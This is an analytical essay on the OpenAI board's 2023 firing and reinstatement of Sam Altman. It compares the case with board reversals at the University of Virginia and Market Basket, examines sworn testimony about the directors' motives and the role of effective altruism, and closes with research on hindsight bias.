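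On that evidence, OpenAI's directors should have had a fairly easy time, since nobody in the company had more formal authority. One possible reason they didn't is that the senior people in these experiments had subordinates or led the team, whereas the independent directors did not manage OpenAI's staff and many employees may have regarded them as outsiders.

The research on rebels also poorly predicts who would accuse the directors of ideology. It suggests that people who had gone along with Altman, such as his employees, should resent the directors most. But the employees' letter accused the board of incompetence. The charge of ideology came largely from investors and columnists, and a columnist at National Review had no compliance of his own to defend. Bashir's experiments fit the columnists' readers better, because the participants had no part in the dispute and only had to recognize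 a type of person. But the experiments can show only that such reactions are possible. OpenAI's staff had jobs and shares at stake, which was enough reason to oppose the firing even if they felt no resentment of do-gooders.

### Telling disclosure from a smear

The main counterargument is that people ought to know who is making a decision and who has funded them. Toner and McCauley's ties were real, and even Lovely thought Semafor was right to contest OpenAI's denial that any director was an effective altruist.

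A shared belief can also affect how much outsiders can infer from a board's decision. Suppose a neutral board would fire an honest chief executive in 1 case out of 100 and a dishonest one in 50 out of 100. A firing is then 50 times as likely if the chief executive is dishonest. If a board with strong fears about AI would fire the honest one in 10 cases and the dishonest one in 60, a firing is only six times as likely under dishonesty. It is still evidence of dishonesty, but weaker. The numbers are invented, but they show why it was reasonable to ask about the directors' beliefs in November 2023, when the public had little evidence besides the directors' word. Once the directors produce specific incidents that others can check, their beliefs matter much less.

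Four questions help to separate disclosure from a smear:

1. Can the critic point to a specific tie, such as a job, a grant or a statement, for each person accused?
2. Does the critic explain how that tie could have changed the decision?
3. Does the critic answer the original complaint, or admit that there is too little evidence to judge it?
4. Does the critic apply the same standard to people on the other side, and to himself or herself?

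The third question matters most, because a critic can describe someone's affiliations accurately and still use them to avoid the complaint. In November 2023 no outsider could have answered the board's complaint, and the fair response was to say so. Roberts came close when he admitted he was uncertain, while The Daily Beast dismissed the complaint without evidence about whether Altman had been candid.

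Semafor did badly on the first question, because of its claim about Adam D'Angelo, and worse on the fourth. Its article mentioned Bankman-Fried's role in the movement and his backing of a prediction market that effective altruists used. According to Lovely, the article did not disclose that he had once been Semafor's largest outside investor, with $10 million of the $25 million it raised before its launch.

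The same test applies to the board's defenders. Mowshowitz does well on the third question, because most of his post is about what Altman did. But he blames the false story on "Altman's allies" without naming any or tracing the story to them, and he objects to this kind of claim about a group when the group is effective altruists.

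## The case that weak process and weak power caused the failures

The directors' beliefs may help to explain why they fired Sam Altman, but not why he was back within five days, even though nobody seriously disputed the board's right to dismiss him. Some observers explain his return in terms of power. A board has *formal power* when the rules let it make a decision, and *effective power* when it can make the decision last. Effective power usually requires staff who will keep working, money, good information and an explanation that other people accept.

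In *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, said of the board and Altman, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." He added that if the board had been powerless all along, it was probably good that everyone now knew.

This view is compatible with much of the ideological account of the directors' motives. Understanding AI assumed that the four directors thought they were protecting humanity from superhuman AI, but attributed their defeat to a lack of support among ordinary staff. On that reading, directors with quite different beliefs would have lost too.

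Several legal scholars drew conclusions about companies in general. Roberto Tallarita argued that a company serious about a social purpose must limit the power of both its investors and its executives (his article is summarized in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance*, 2023). Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma concluded in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* (2023) that a society that wants to slow AI down will have to do it by law.

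### What the staff stood to lose, and what Microsoft offered

OpenAI was a private company, so its employees could not sell their shares on a stock exchange. Altman's firing derailed a share sale, at a valuation of $86 billion, that was their chance to turn those shares into cash. *Navigating Board Turbulence* (2024), an analysis by the law firm Foley & Lardner, reports that Josh Kushner's venture fund, Thrive Capital, was leading the sale and that it was back on track once Altman returned.

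By the morning after Altman's firing, Microsoft had set up a subsidiary to hire him, Greg Brockman and anyone who followed them, and to take over those employees' equity stakes, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*, which reported on Satya Nadella's 2026 testimony. This would have cost about $25 billion, an estimate that Gulf News attributes to a co-founder and The American Bazaar to Microsoft. That averages about $32 million for each of 770 employees, though the real stakes must have varied widely.

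With that offer in place, signing the letter to the board carried little financial risk. If the directors gave in, the share sale could go ahead. If they refused, the signers could take jobs at Microsoft and perhaps be paid for their lost shares, though it is unclear how many knew about the possible payment. The signers may have been sincere, but their signatures are a poor measure of how much they would have given up for Altman.

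According to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial defends partnership with OpenAI*, Helen Toner testified that Microsoft's involvement had "significantly increased the credibility" of the staff's threat to leave. She said it had also "changed the calculus" for the board about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission.

Before Microsoft's offer, a board willing to let OpenAI collapse could at least expect the collapse to interrupt the work. After it, the same researchers could carry on at Microsoft with no nonprofit above them, so destroying the company would no longer stop what it was doing. The directors gave way once letting OpenAI collapse would have achieved very little, which weakens the critics' claim that they would sacrifice anything for their beliefs. It doesn't show that those beliefs were moderate, though, because a board that cared only about preventing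 extinction might have made the same choice.

Microsoft had other ways to press the board. It could have withheld the computing power that OpenAI's products ran on, as Fortune (2023) pointed out that Monday. During the negotiations, Nadella also vetoed some proposed directors and approved others, according to California Insider, although Microsoft had no formal right to choose them.

The directors made their position worse. Nadella testified that he couldn't get clear answers from them about the specifics of their decision, Courthouse News reported, and Ilya Sutskever later testified that the process had been rushed. A fuller explanation might have won over some employees or made Microsoft hesitate.

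But better preparation might have made no difference. A reader commenting on the forum post *OpenAI The Battle of the Board* argued that Altman already had control in practice, since more than 90 percent of the staff would threaten to quit for him and a major funder would back them. If so, even a careful board would have lost, whereas if the main problem was the process, better preparation could have saved the decision. People who blame "governance" for what happened often fail to distinguish these two explanations.

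### The University of Virginia, 2012

In two earlier cases that involved neither AI nor a safety movement, a board removed a leader and then had to reinstate them. The main account of the first case is *College and University Governance* (2013), an investigation by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP).

On 8 June 2012 Helen Dragas, a property developer who chaired the University of Virginia's governing board, asked the president, Teresa Sullivan, to resign. Dragas had spent several weeks sounding out the other members one at a time. Only one disagreed outright, and none asked for a meeting or spoke to Sullivan. The board also ignored a procedure for evaluating the president that it had adopted seven months earlier. Sullivan, who told the investigators she had received no warning, agreed to resign, and the board announced her resignation on Sunday 10 June.

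The announcement quoted her as citing "a philosophical difference of opinion" with the board. She later said she had no idea what the difference was, and that she and Dragas had used the phrase because the press release needed a reason. Dragas told deans and vice presidents that the university faced "an existential threat" to its greatness from tight budgets, the coming retirement of many professors and the spread of online teaching. She said it needed a strategic plan, a bold leader and a much faster pace of change.

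The AAUP's investigators found little basis for these complaints. Everyone who knew the university's finances assured them that the university was financially sound. It had been running online projects for about two decades, but the board had not informed itself about them. As for the missing plan, Sullivan had been explicitly told when she was appointed not to write one.

The board then lost, within days, nearly everyone it needed:

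- On 17 June the faculty senate passed a vote of no confidence in the board, after the provost questioned in public whether he still wanted to help lead the university.
- On 18 June about 2,000 people rallied outside the board's meeting.
- On 21 June the deans called for Sullivan to stay.
- On 22 June the dean whom the board had named as interim president suspended talks about taking the job.

Some donors withdrew their support or threatened to. The state supplied less than 6 percent of the university's budget, so the board could not ignore them. On 22 June Virginia's governor, Robert McDonnell, told the board to reach a final decision by the 26th or he would ask every member to resign, but he didn't tell them what to decide. On 26 June the board voted unanimously to keep Sullivan.

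Dragas blamed the process. "In my view, we did the right thing, the wrong way," she wrote five days before the reversal. Hunter Rawlings, president of the Association of American Universities, called the episode the most egregious mismanagement by a governing board he had ever seen. The AAUP accused Dragas of acting in ignorance and with "a mindset of entrepreneurial control" suited to a small business. In December the university's accreditor put it on warning for a year, partly over fears that a minority could control the board.

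Some also suspected the influence of an outside movement. The American Council of Trustees and Alumni (ACTA) campaigns for university trustees to use their authority more actively and had taken part in training new board members. Its president, Anne Neal, emailed the board on 16 June to call the removal "courageous". The Cavalier Daily (2013), the student newspaper, later obtained correspondence between Neal and the board through a freedom of information request.

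The AAUP admitted that no document showed a hidden plan, but wrote that it could not discount ACTA's "indirect influence". This is a weak basis for attributing the decision to ACTA. Neal's email was sent six days after the announcement, so it cannot have caused the removal, though it may have encouraged the board to hold out. The AAUP is also not a neutral party, because it represents professors and ACTA wants trustees to defer less to professors.

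Dragas suffered less from defeat than Toner did. The governor renominated her, and the legislature confirmed her in January 2013. She gave up the chair that June, after which the AAUP said it was guardedly optimistic about the university, as Higher Ed Dive reported.

### Market Basket, 2014

Market Basket, a family-owned supermarket chain in New England, had 71 stores and 25,000 employees in 2014, none of them in a union. Its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, ran it well and saw little need for a board. In 2009 he told the directors that it was not his style to come to them "to request and ask for permission".

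Arthur T. Demoulas kept control for as long as one relative by marriage voted with his side of the family. When she switched sides, his cousin and rival, Arthur S. Demoulas, gained a majority. *We Are Market Basket*, a business-school case study (Ton, Kochan and Reavis, 2015), dates the switch to June 2013. A Delaware judge puts it a year later in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026), but the earlier date fits better with the new board's decision in July 2013 to suspend some of Arthur T.'s powers.

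On 23 June 2014 the board fired him. Laster quotes its stated grounds, a "failure to provide information to the Board", along with not attending or meeting the directors when they asked. These grounds are similar to the complaint about candour at OpenAI. In public, however, the company's board said new management would let the company "maximize its potential".

On 18 July most of the 200 office staff, 300 warehouse workers and 65 drivers walked out. Fewer than 600 people could stop a company of 25,000 because the shops depended on them for deliveries. Customers joined in and taped receipts from rival supermarkets to the windows. Sales fell by more than 90 percent in less than two weeks. More than 160 mayors and state legislators signed petitions supporting a boycott, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Market Basket sold to ousted CEO Arthur T. Demoulas*.

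The board fired eight managers it believed were the organizers, set deadlines for employees to return to work, and held a job fair that few people attended. Steve Paulenka, one of the fired employees, told WBUR (2014), "we're not coming back until the boss comes back". The company was close to bankruptcy when the cousin's side agreed on 27 August to sell its 50.5 percent stake to Demoulas and his sisters for $1.6 billion, and Demoulas returned to work.

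As at OpenAI, the staff had money at stake. The company paid 15 to 20 percent of an eligible employee's wages into a profit-sharing fund, and many employees feared that the new board would sell the chain. But the strikers went six weeks without pay, while OpenAI's staff only had to threaten to leave. The protest was also less spontaneous than it looked. Laster found that Demoulas had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether store managers would lock the doors if the cousins fired him. A chief executive can build this kind of support in advance, and a board may not learn how much he has until it acts.

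Critics accused the board of greed. A supplier's petition claimed that removing Demoulas would sacrifice customers and employees for higher prices and profits, and the board had given that charge some support in 2013 by voting to pay shareholders $300 million. Kochan's *What the Market Basket deal says about American workers* (2014) presented the revolt as a defence of a business model that worked. CBS News' *Market Basket marks 10 years since unprecedented summer of employee protests* attributed the firing to a family feud. Neither greed nor a feud explains away the complaint that Demoulas withheld information. He admitted at a trial more than eleven years after the firing that he had not given the board what it was asking for.

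### How the blame changed with the people

Each of the three boards had the votes to act, and none failed over its legal right to do so. Each then found that it could not run the organization against the opposition of its staff and funders. The two older cases show that a board can fail in this way without effective altruism or a fear of AI.

Critics blamed different things depending on who had lost. They blamed a corporate mindset when the board was full of business people, a feud when a relative controlled the board, and effective altruism when two members came from that movement. In each case they picked out something true about the losers, but that doesn't show it caused the decision. OpenAI's directors also faced more ordinary insults. IMD's *OpenAI* (2023), an article from a Swiss business school, quoted "hopelessly idealistic" and "embarrassingly inept" from social media that week.

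The comparison helps defenders of OpenAI's board less than they might like. Virginia had no safety movement, but some people there had strong convictions. Dragas believed that universities were about to change completely and that gradual reform would not save hers. The AAUP thought this conviction was the reason she didn't check her facts or consult anyone. If so, belief and bad process can both explain the same failure, because people who feel certain may see no need to build support. The same could be true of OpenAI's directors. A critic who blames ideology could accept everything about Microsoft's leverage and still argue that a less convinced board would have noticed it beforehand.

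Market Basket also counts against blaming process alone. The board lost in 2014 even though its firing of Demoulas surprised no one. It had cut back his powers a year earlier, nearly every store director had written to warn it against firing him, and it had two replacements ready on the day.

Eleven years later, a different Market Basket board removed Demoulas again, this time successfully. His sisters, who by then owned about 61 percent of the shares, had brought in three outside directors. Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, describes what these directors did. In August 2024 they gave Demoulas a written list of problems to fix. The following spring, they heard that his lieutenants were preparing another walkout. In response, they formed a committee that excluded his one ally on the board, suspended him and key members of his team, and hired a former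 acting US attorney to investigate.

The directors fired Demoulas in September 2025 after mediation failed, and Laster upheld the decision in April 2026 (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). Demoulas's lawyers had again blamed family strife, according to Bloomberg Law's *Beloved New England Grocery Chain’s Family Feud Trial Winds Down* (2026), but this time the directors could answer with a file of specific complaints.

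Nobody can tell from this case whether the better process or the shift in power mattered more, because the later directors changed both at once. Besides improving the process, they suspended the people best placed to organize a walkout before one began. Goodwin stresses the process, but Goodwin's subject is how to win in court, and no court forced the 2014 board to give in.

This comparison includes Virginia and Market Basket because their boards had to back down, so they can't establish a general rule either. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 boards that fire a chief executive have to reverse the decision, and that all 10 lacked the staff's support. If 500 of the other 990 also lacked it, unpopular firings would still nearly always stand. The actual number of boards that lacked support but prevailed can't be worked out from famous cases because, as Foley & Lardner note, many removals never become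 public.

The argument also risks being circular. If the only sign that a board lacked effective power is that it lost, then "it lost because it lacked power" cannot be proved wrong. A fair test would need a large sample of removals, and would measure staff support, dependence on outside money and the quality of the board's explanation before anyone knew the result. The store directors' letters at Market Basket are that kind of evidence. For OpenAI, the nearest equivalent is the board's dependence on Microsoft's money and computing power, which was known well before November 2023. The staff's loyalty to Altman became clear only after the directors had fired him.

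## What the OpenAI directors were acting on

The directors lost because of the balance of power at OpenAI, but that doesn't explain why they acted. Evidence about their motives came out over two and a half years, and nearly everyone who supplied it had something to gain or lose. OpenAI was defending its chief executive, the directors were defending their votes, and Elon Musk's lawyers were trying to win a lawsuit. The people who blamed effective altruism in November 2023 had almost none of this evidence.

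### The board's statements and the WilmerHale review

When the directors announced the firing, they complained about Sam Altman's lack of candour but did not allege that a product was dangerous. On the Sunday they repeated the complaint more plainly, saying that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). They also called their decision "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Before the end of the year, Helen Toner wrote on X that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (quoted in Xataka On, *We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter*).

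The first outside examination came from the law firm WilmerHale. Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired it on 8 December 2023. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings:

- The board's announcement accurately gave its decision and its reasons.
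- The directors did not act out of worry about unsafe or insecure products, the speed of OpenAI's work, its money, or what it had told investors, customers and partners.
- The directors had lost trust in Altman. They believed that removing him would ease internal management problems, and they did not expect it to destabilize the company.
- They acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.
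- They acted within their "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

Taylor also told reporters that the review had found the old board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

If WilmerHale was right, The Daily Beast was wrong to treat the complaint about candour as a pretext. But OpenAI wrote the summary of WilmerHale's findings and kept the full report private. The finding that the directors had no worries about OpenAI's products calls for some caution, because a company that sells AI has an obvious interest in announcing it. The finding that the directors' announcement stated their reasons accurately is easier to believe, since OpenAI had just reinstated Altman and had little to gain from it. Even if the announcement was accurate, the directors could still have been wrong about Altman.

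The words about discretion settle even less, because a board can use its discretion badly and a firing that nothing required can still be wise. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a LessWrong post, suggests that "mandate" probably refers to a legal obligation, and that law firms usually leave other judgments to the client. Toner and Tasha McCauley complained in The Economist that OpenAI had given few specifics. The post responds that companies typically keep such reports private, and that the old board had also given few specifics.

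Taylor announced that the new board had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Greg Brockman were the right leaders. Adam D'Angelo was still a director, so he apparently endorsed Altman in March after voting to fire him in November. He may have changed his mind about Altman's honesty or decided that OpenAI could not do without Altman.

### Toner's examples

In a May 2024 interview, Toner, one of the directors, described specific incidents on the record. The LessWrong post checked them against the evidence then available and found most minor or impossible to confirm.

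Altman did not dispute that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch. He replied that OpenAI had considered it a low-key research release, and that the model behind it had been available for about eight months. The author thought the lack of notice would be clear misconduct only if Altman had broken a rule or expectation set by the board, and nobody had published one.

OpenAI said it had put the startup fund in Altman's name because that was the quickest way to get started, and that he had no financial interest in it. The author found public statements by Altman that he held no equity in OpenAI, but none that he had no financial interest at all.

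The most serious allegation was that Altman had lied to other directors to get Toner off the board. At that point the allegation came from Toner and anonymous sources, and Altman said he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with her recollection. Toner dated the incident to late October 2023, when the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about firing him. So the alleged lie, which Zvi Mowshowitz considers reason enough to fire Altman, may have confirmed a decision the directors were already forming.

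The claim closest to AI safety, that Altman had misinformed the board about OpenAI's safety processes, was the least detailed. Toner said this had made it "basically impossible" to know how well those processes were working. The post says this could be very important, but it was written without any documents or particulars to go on.

Toner also said that two executives had come to the board in October 2023. According to Gizmodo, the executives said they couldn't trust Altman and didn't believe he would change, and they showed the directors screenshots. The public learned where such screenshots had come from through sworn testimony, a year and a half after Toner's account.

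### Sutskever's memo

Ilya Sutskever confirmed to lawyers in Musk's case on 1 October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the three independent directors. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the directors should fire Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the discussions with the directors, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

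Sutskever thought D'Angelo had "most likely" asked for the evidence in the memo, though he could not rule out that all three independent directors had asked together. D'Angelo was the only one of the three with no documented ties to effective altruism.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The questioning also brought out how little Sutskever had checked:

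| Claim in the memo | Sutskever's source | Who could have confirmed it, but was not asked by him |
|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, who had talked to Brad Lightcap | Lightcap |
| Stripe, a payments company, had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Brockman |
| Altman had lied to Murati about a colleague's view of a safety review | Murati's screenshots | Jason Kwon, the colleague |
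| Altman had subtly retaliated against Murati for her criticism | Murati's screenshots | Diane Yoon, who had attended their meetings |
| Altman had told Sutskever and another researcher conflicting things about how OpenAI would be run | His own experience | |

In the memo, Sutskever suggested that the board talk to several people, including two OpenAI employees, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had followed this up. When OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He explained that he had fully believed Murati and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

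This makes the memo weaker evidence that Altman was dishonest, but it weakens the memo much less as evidence of the directors' motives, because directors can sincerely act on claims they have not checked. The memo was also not all hearsay, since Murati worked directly under Altman and the screenshots record what people wrote, although the person choosing them can leave things out.

Sutskever, who had voted with the directors, called the process "rushed" and said this was because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. His account supports the milder charge against the directors, that they were poor at the job. He had also considered removing Altman for at least a year. He objected to the word "planning" because removal had not been feasible until several directors left and the majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". His wait for votes makes the firing look more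 like a plot. It also means that his complaint predated all the disputes of autumn 2023.

In the parts of the memo that Eddy took Sutskever through, almost all the complaints were about management. For example, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the rival Anthropic, had demanded to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting the demand. The safety review was an exception, but even there Sutskever's complaint was that Altman had lied about it.

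When he testified, Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Evidence unsealed in the case valued his vested shares at $4 billion at the time of Altman's firing, which he supported despite that stake. His testimony that he had believed Altman was a liar is fairly credible because it was unhelpful to OpenAI. His testimony about Toner was much more favourable to the company.

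### Toner and Anthropic

In October 2023 Toner and two colleagues published a paper on how companies and governments signal their intentions. The paper contrasted OpenAI's release of ChatGPT with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot. Fortune described it as favouring Anthropic, and Sutskever remembered it mainly as praise for a competitor. He found it "a strange thing for her to do" as a director and "not far from obviously inappropriate". At one point he told Altman he supported removing her from the board.

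The paper is good evidence that Toner thought Anthropic had behaved more responsibly than OpenAI, but weaker evidence that she voted to fire Altman for that reason. Sutskever disliked the paper enough to want her off the board, yet within weeks he also voted to fire Altman.

Sutskever also gave the context for a remark by Toner that critics had used as an example of fanaticism. After the firing, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent, and Sutskever recalled her saying so even more directly. He could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which she would be right, but thought the answer at that moment was "definitely" no.

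Toner's reply is a defensible reading of the mission, since a nonprofit set up to make AI benefit humanity need not keep a particular company alive. But she made it while several hundred people's jobs were at risk, and in response to an argument about consequences. A director concerned only that the chief executive was untruthful would have had little reason to go that far. The remark therefore supports the ideology view of how much Toner was prepared to sacrifice. It is weaker evidence of why she had voted to remove Altman, because she made it after the vote.

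That same November, Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the board had approached Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI and Anthropic, as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. Sutskever described a board call about the proposal on the weekend after the firing, followed by a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and his sister Daniela. They expressed excitement but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended "extremely briefly" after they began. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He recalled the other directors being "a lot more supportive", and Toner the most supportive.

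In a post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*, Toner denied arranging the call and disagreed that the other directors had supported a merger. But she testified, according to AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*, that she had thought making Amodei chief executive was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". According to Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, she explained that the whole executive team was threatening to resign, and that Murati, whom the board had expected to steady the company, was no longer willing to serve.

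A merger would have put OpenAI under people some directors probably trusted more on safety. Critics can reasonably ask why a board worried about candour would turn to its closest rival. One answer is that very few people had run a company like OpenAI, and the board needed somebody within hours. The talks also came after the vote, and nobody has produced evidence that the directors were considering a merger beforehand. When the talks failed, the board chose Emmett Shear, who had no comparable ties.

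OpenAI's own counsel, Eddy, asked Sutskever whether Toner and Holden Karnofsky had been associated with Open Philanthropy, and whether Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei. She also established that Daniela and Dario Amodei were siblings and that both worked at Anthropic. Sutskever's lawyer objected that all these questions were irrelevant and a waste of time.

Lawyers routinely look for bias, and a possible conflict of interest is a more definite charge than ideology. If Toner had stood to gain from Anthropic's success, that would have mattered whatever she believed about AI. But the answers established only connections through a former employer and another person's family. They did not show that Toner had a stake in Anthropic or that these connections affected her vote. Eddy also asked whether Toner and McCauley attended board meetings in person and whether Sutskever considered them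 experts in AI safety, so OpenAI's side raised both incompetence and outside loyalties in one afternoon.

### The testimony in May 2026

Jurors in Musk's case heard recorded depositions from Murati, Toner and McCauley. Murati was probably the most awkward witness for everyone, because she criticised both Altman and the board. She described Altman as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026), and said he had sometimes deceived her. But she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" (quoted in Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, 2026).

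Murati described her concerns as "completely management related", and some dated from long before the crisis. Field reported on a document of 30 September 2022, apparently shared with Altman, in which Murati complained of "constant panic" and changing priorities. This makes it unlikely that she invented her complaints to help remove him. It also helps explain how she could supply the evidence but oppose his removal, since she may have wanted him to behave better without wanting him fired.

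One part of Murati's testimony did involve safety. OpenAI had an internal panel, the deployment safety board, that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided that one model, which The New Yorker had identified as GPT-4 Turbo, did not need this review. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth. According to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, she said no, and she had compared Altman's account with that of Kwon, the head of the legal department, and found that they differed. She called this a "misalignment" between the two men. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reported the exchange as testimony under oath that Altman had lied to her.

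Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review. David Schizer, a governance expert paid by Musk's side, told the jury that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer was assuming that Molo's facts were true, as The Mendocino Voice explained. Murati's evidence concerned what Altman had told her, not whether the review took place. Sutskever, who had put the incident in his memo, admitted that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the panel. He also realized in hindsight that he hadn't known whether Altman opposed a review, though he once thought he did.

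The incident is decent evidence that Altman misreported a colleague's advice, though a misunderstanding between him and Kwon could also explain the difference. It is weak evidence that OpenAI skipped a review. Other complaints of this kind included one about the deployment of GPT-4 in India, which TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists among the "red flags" that led to the firing.

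Toner's testimony repeated much of her 2024 account, but she said more about why the launch of ChatGPT had mattered. She had not been surprised to learn of it from Twitter, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded from it that Altman did not want to help the board oversee him. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, told the court that the "entire board" had expressed extreme concern about the lack of communication. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she was not a neutral witness, but she was not part of the effective altruism story either.

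McCauley described three groups of concerns: resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior executives. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She tied her doubts about Altman to her expectations about AI, worrying about whether the nonprofit was really overseeing the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

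Murati made the same connection more bluntly in a text message on the Sunday night of the crisis. Altman had asked her whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. Field reported that she replied it wouldn't matter, because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want Altman's "hand on agi". This may be the best piece of evidence for the ideology view, because Murati had been talking to the directors that night and had no reason to expect a jury to read her words. Still, she was hurriedly summarizing other people's views to a man she was trying to bring back. Her message would also make sense if the directors simply thought Altman too dishonest to be trusted with something so powerful. And she was wrong about the letter, because the directors gave way within two days of it.

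Molo read Altman the names of four witnesses, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, who had said under oath that Altman lied, misled or deceived. Altman answered that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. He told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

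Musk lost the case because he had sued too late. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge adopted an advisory jury's non-binding finding and dismissed his claims. The verdict therefore did not decide whether Altman had deceived the board or whether the directors should have fired him. Even a victory for Musk would not have answered those questions, because his complaint was that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The testimony is still useful because people gave it under oath.

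### Why candour and safety are hard to separate

WilmerHale treated a loss of trust and a concern about product safety as different explanations for the firing. At most companies they would be. For example, a supermarket director who thinks the chief executive is lying about his expenses has no new reason to think the food is unsafe.

OpenAI's directors depended on Altman for much of what they knew about safety, and they had no simple test of their own. Toner testified that building AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", that there was no clear-cut way to establish that a model was safe, and that even the deployment safety board's methods had only become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If the directors could not determine scientifically whether a model was safe, they had to ask whether the company had followed its procedures, and for that they needed honest reports.

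WilmerHale found no concern about product safety behind the directors' decision, though the directors themselves connected it to the mission. A hypothetical example shows how both could happen. Suppose one release in ten skips its safety review. If the chief executive always admits it, the board can look into each case. If he conceals half of the skipped reviews, about 5 percent of the releases he presents as properly reviewed were not, and the board cannot tell which. The directors then have a safety problem without evidence against any particular product.

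The complaints about a false report of what McCauley thought, an undisclosed role in a fund, and executives set against one another would trouble any company's board, whether or not its work raised safety concerns. The complaints about safety procedures can't be separated from safety, because the information Altman allegedly got wrong was about it.

The directors' beliefs about AI probably made them less forgiving. McCauley's remark about rising stakes, Murati's text, and Toner's willingness to see the company destroyed all suggest this. Many critics claimed much more than that in 2023. But the memo came from Sutskever and most of its material from Murati, neither of whom had documented ties to effective altruism. They complained mainly about how Altman treated people and whether he told the truth.

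The directors could have done more to find out which kind of problem they had. Kwon could have told them whether Altman had misreported his advice, and perhaps whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through its review. Sutskever never asked him, and could not recall the directors discussing interviews with the people named in the memo. Sutskever feared that Altman would hear about the inquiry and stop it, and each interview would have made that more likely. The directors avoided that danger by keeping the inquiry secret, but they had to rely on Murati to stand behind claims that nobody else had confirmed. Toner testified that after the firing, Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that she had been a significant factor in the decision.

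## What failure shows about whether an intervention was right

In November 2023 the public could see that the directors had lost, but had not seen Ilya Sutskever's memo or Mira Murati's screenshots. Two biases encourage people to treat a defeat like that as a sign that the losers were wrong. Outcome bias leads people to judge a decision by its result, and hindsight bias leads people who know a result to overestimate how predictable it was.

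### Experiments on hindsight and outcomes

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments on hindsight bias in 1975, in a paper that a medical journal later reprinted as a classic (Fischhoff, 2003, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*). In the first experiment, 367 students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Each account came with four possible outcomes. Some students read only this material. The others also read a sentence saying that one of the four outcomes had happened, which was false for most of them. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

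In one group, students who didn't know how the war ended gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average. Those who read that the British had won gave it 57 percent. False endings had the same effect. Reading that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21 to 38 percent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in every one, students gave an outcome a higher chance if they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

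The result also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students rated, on a seven-point scale, how much it mattered that British officers had learned caution from early defeats. They rated it 5.8 if they thought the British had won and 4.1 if they thought the Gurkhas had.

Telling people to ignore the result hardly helped. In a second experiment, 80 students were asked to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and they still rated that outcome 9.2 points higher than students who really didn't know. In a third, 94 students guessed what other, uninformed students had said, and knowing the outcome raised their guesses by 8.7 points. A critic who claims that a board should have seen its defeat coming is making a similar guess.

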